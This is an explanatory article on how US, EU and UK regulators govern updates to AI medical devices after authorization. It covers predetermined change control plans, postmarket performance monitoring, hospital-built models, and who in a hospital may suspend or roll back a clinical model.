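Once the FDA has authorized a medical device, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness usually needs a new submission. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the manufacturer plans in advance and the FDA reviews, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current version dates from August 2025. A plan should have three parts:

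1. A description of the planned changes, including how the device should perform after them.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every six months with the same inputs, test it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release it only if sensitivity stayed above a stated level. If the FDA authorized the plan, each new version that met its terms could go into use without another submission.

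A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission, as does a major change in the device's intended use. Extending an adult sepsis model to children would probably be such a change. Minor changes need no submission even without a plan, but the manufacturer must document them. For the highest-risk devices, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application.

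Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that preceded any changes made under the plan. This limits bio-creep between products, because a series of slightly worse updates to the existing device does not lower the standard for the new one.

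Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorized plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). About 72% of the plans reported all three parts and a way of notifying users, the four elements the researchers looked for. Most of the notification plans relied on changes to labels or instructions, and only a third included a notice in the software, where a nurse would be more likely to see it.

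The guidance covers software that updates itself automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". But *AEGIS*, an article on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorization. There seems to be no public count of authorized devices that learn continuously, so it is unclear whether any exist. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against treating a plan as general permission for a model to keep learning on its own or for a manufacturer to replace it freely.

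### Generative AI and monitoring after approval

Generative AI makes it harder to list changes in advance, because a device may depend on a language model that another company controls. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards, in a discussion paper that does not change the rules.

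One proposal would classify risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Another would let developers of the underlying models give the FDA a confidential file about them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker telling the regulator what its capsules contain without telling the drug company. The file could help reviewers understand a model that the device maker did not build, but submission would be voluntary and hospitals would not see the file.

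The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two-part view of risk but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It worries that a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device could greatly change the requirements. It also asks the FDA to explain when a silent trial would provide good enough evidence.

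When the performance of a device already in use declines slowly, there is rarely an incident to report. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline for this reason. If a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses one more in every ten deteriorating patients, but no single missed patient shows that the model has changed. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting data drift after a device is in use.

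In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the nonprofit ECRI, announced that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure the devices' performance over time in clinical use. ECRI's reporting network for medical device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports about it. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. The project is still only a plan, but it could address the gap in the FDA's database if it collects outcomes from enough patients.

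### Models that hospitals build themselves

Many of the models in this field come from the hospitals that use them, as at the Mayo Clinic. The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support software from that definition, as long as a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can have trouble telling whether their software qualifies. A nurse can check a score that adds up five vital signs, but a score that combines 97 inputs through hundreds of decision trees is much harder to check.

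Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in 2026 that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants such models neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the idea.

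There is a good argument for treating models that hospitals build themselves differently from those they buy. The hospital has the records, outcomes and developers in one place, so it can often find and correct a problem faster than a distant supplier could. But the same people may build the update, choose the tests and decide whether it passes. A smaller hospital that copied the model would also have fewer patients to test it on and perhaps nobody who understood how it worked.

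### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

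Medical AI must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". Under this regulation, changes go mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices. A retraining plan that satisfies one law may therefore raise questions under the other.

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles are guidance and do not replace the requirements of British device law. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing more suitable rules for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

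In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

### Tighter control or faster updates

People who want faster updates point out that outdated models can harm patients. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change control plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and think manufacturers face barriers that researchers have not yet identified. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. Some opponents of new FDA powers say existing law is flexible enough.

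Supporters of tighter control reply that a new version is not necessarily better. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that manufacturers of medical products have sometimes made changes mainly to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved product or to make comparison harder for competitors, and software is much easier to change than a drug. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose which patients they used to develop and test a device, on something like a nutrition label, and says "There can't be any black boxes." Others doubt that the current law suits devices that change. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the new powers it needed.

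Much of this disagreement depends on how long a review takes and how often it would stop a harmful update. Suppose an outdated model misses five extra deteriorations a month, and a good update would prevent these misses. A faulty update would miss ten more a month, and the hospital would take four months to notice. A six-month review leads to 30 missed cases if the update is good and prevents 40 if it is faulty. Even if the review catches every faulty update, it prevents more missed cases than it causes only when more than 43% of updates are faulty. A two-week review leads to only 2.5 missed cases if the update is good, so the threshold falls to about 6%. This favors quick, well-prepared tests for routine updates and longer reviews for changes that could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

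### Who may switch a model off

Schabacker urges hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management distinguishes between the decisions to override the system immediately, suspend it across a unit, and put it back into use. With a deterioration model, a nurse or doctor should be able to disregard a score that plainly does not fit the patient. A senior clinician on duty could suspend the alerts on a ward without waiting for a committee. Returning the model to use should take longer, because someone has to find the cause of the problem and check the repair.

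A hospital also needs to be able to stop an adaptive model's updates while keeping the current version running. This is enough if the hospital suspects a problem with the new training data but the model's scores are still sound. If the latest version is at fault, the hospital can return to the previous one. When a supplier runs the model, the contract has to let the hospital take these steps itself or name someone at the supplier who can take them at any hour.

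Requiring a clinician to review each result is not a sufficient safeguard. Schabacker gives the example of someone who glances at an X-ray after the software has interpreted it. Unless the hospital audits these reviews, it will not know how often they catch serious errors. A clinician who sees one patient at a time is also unlikely to notice that a model is missing slightly more patients than it did last year, so whoever monitors the model's overall performance needs the authority to suspend it too.

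While a model is off, the hospital needs a substitute, such as more frequent checks of vital signs, and enough staff to carry it out. A drill on a weekend night would show whether the person authorized to stop the alerts answers the phone and knows how to stop them.
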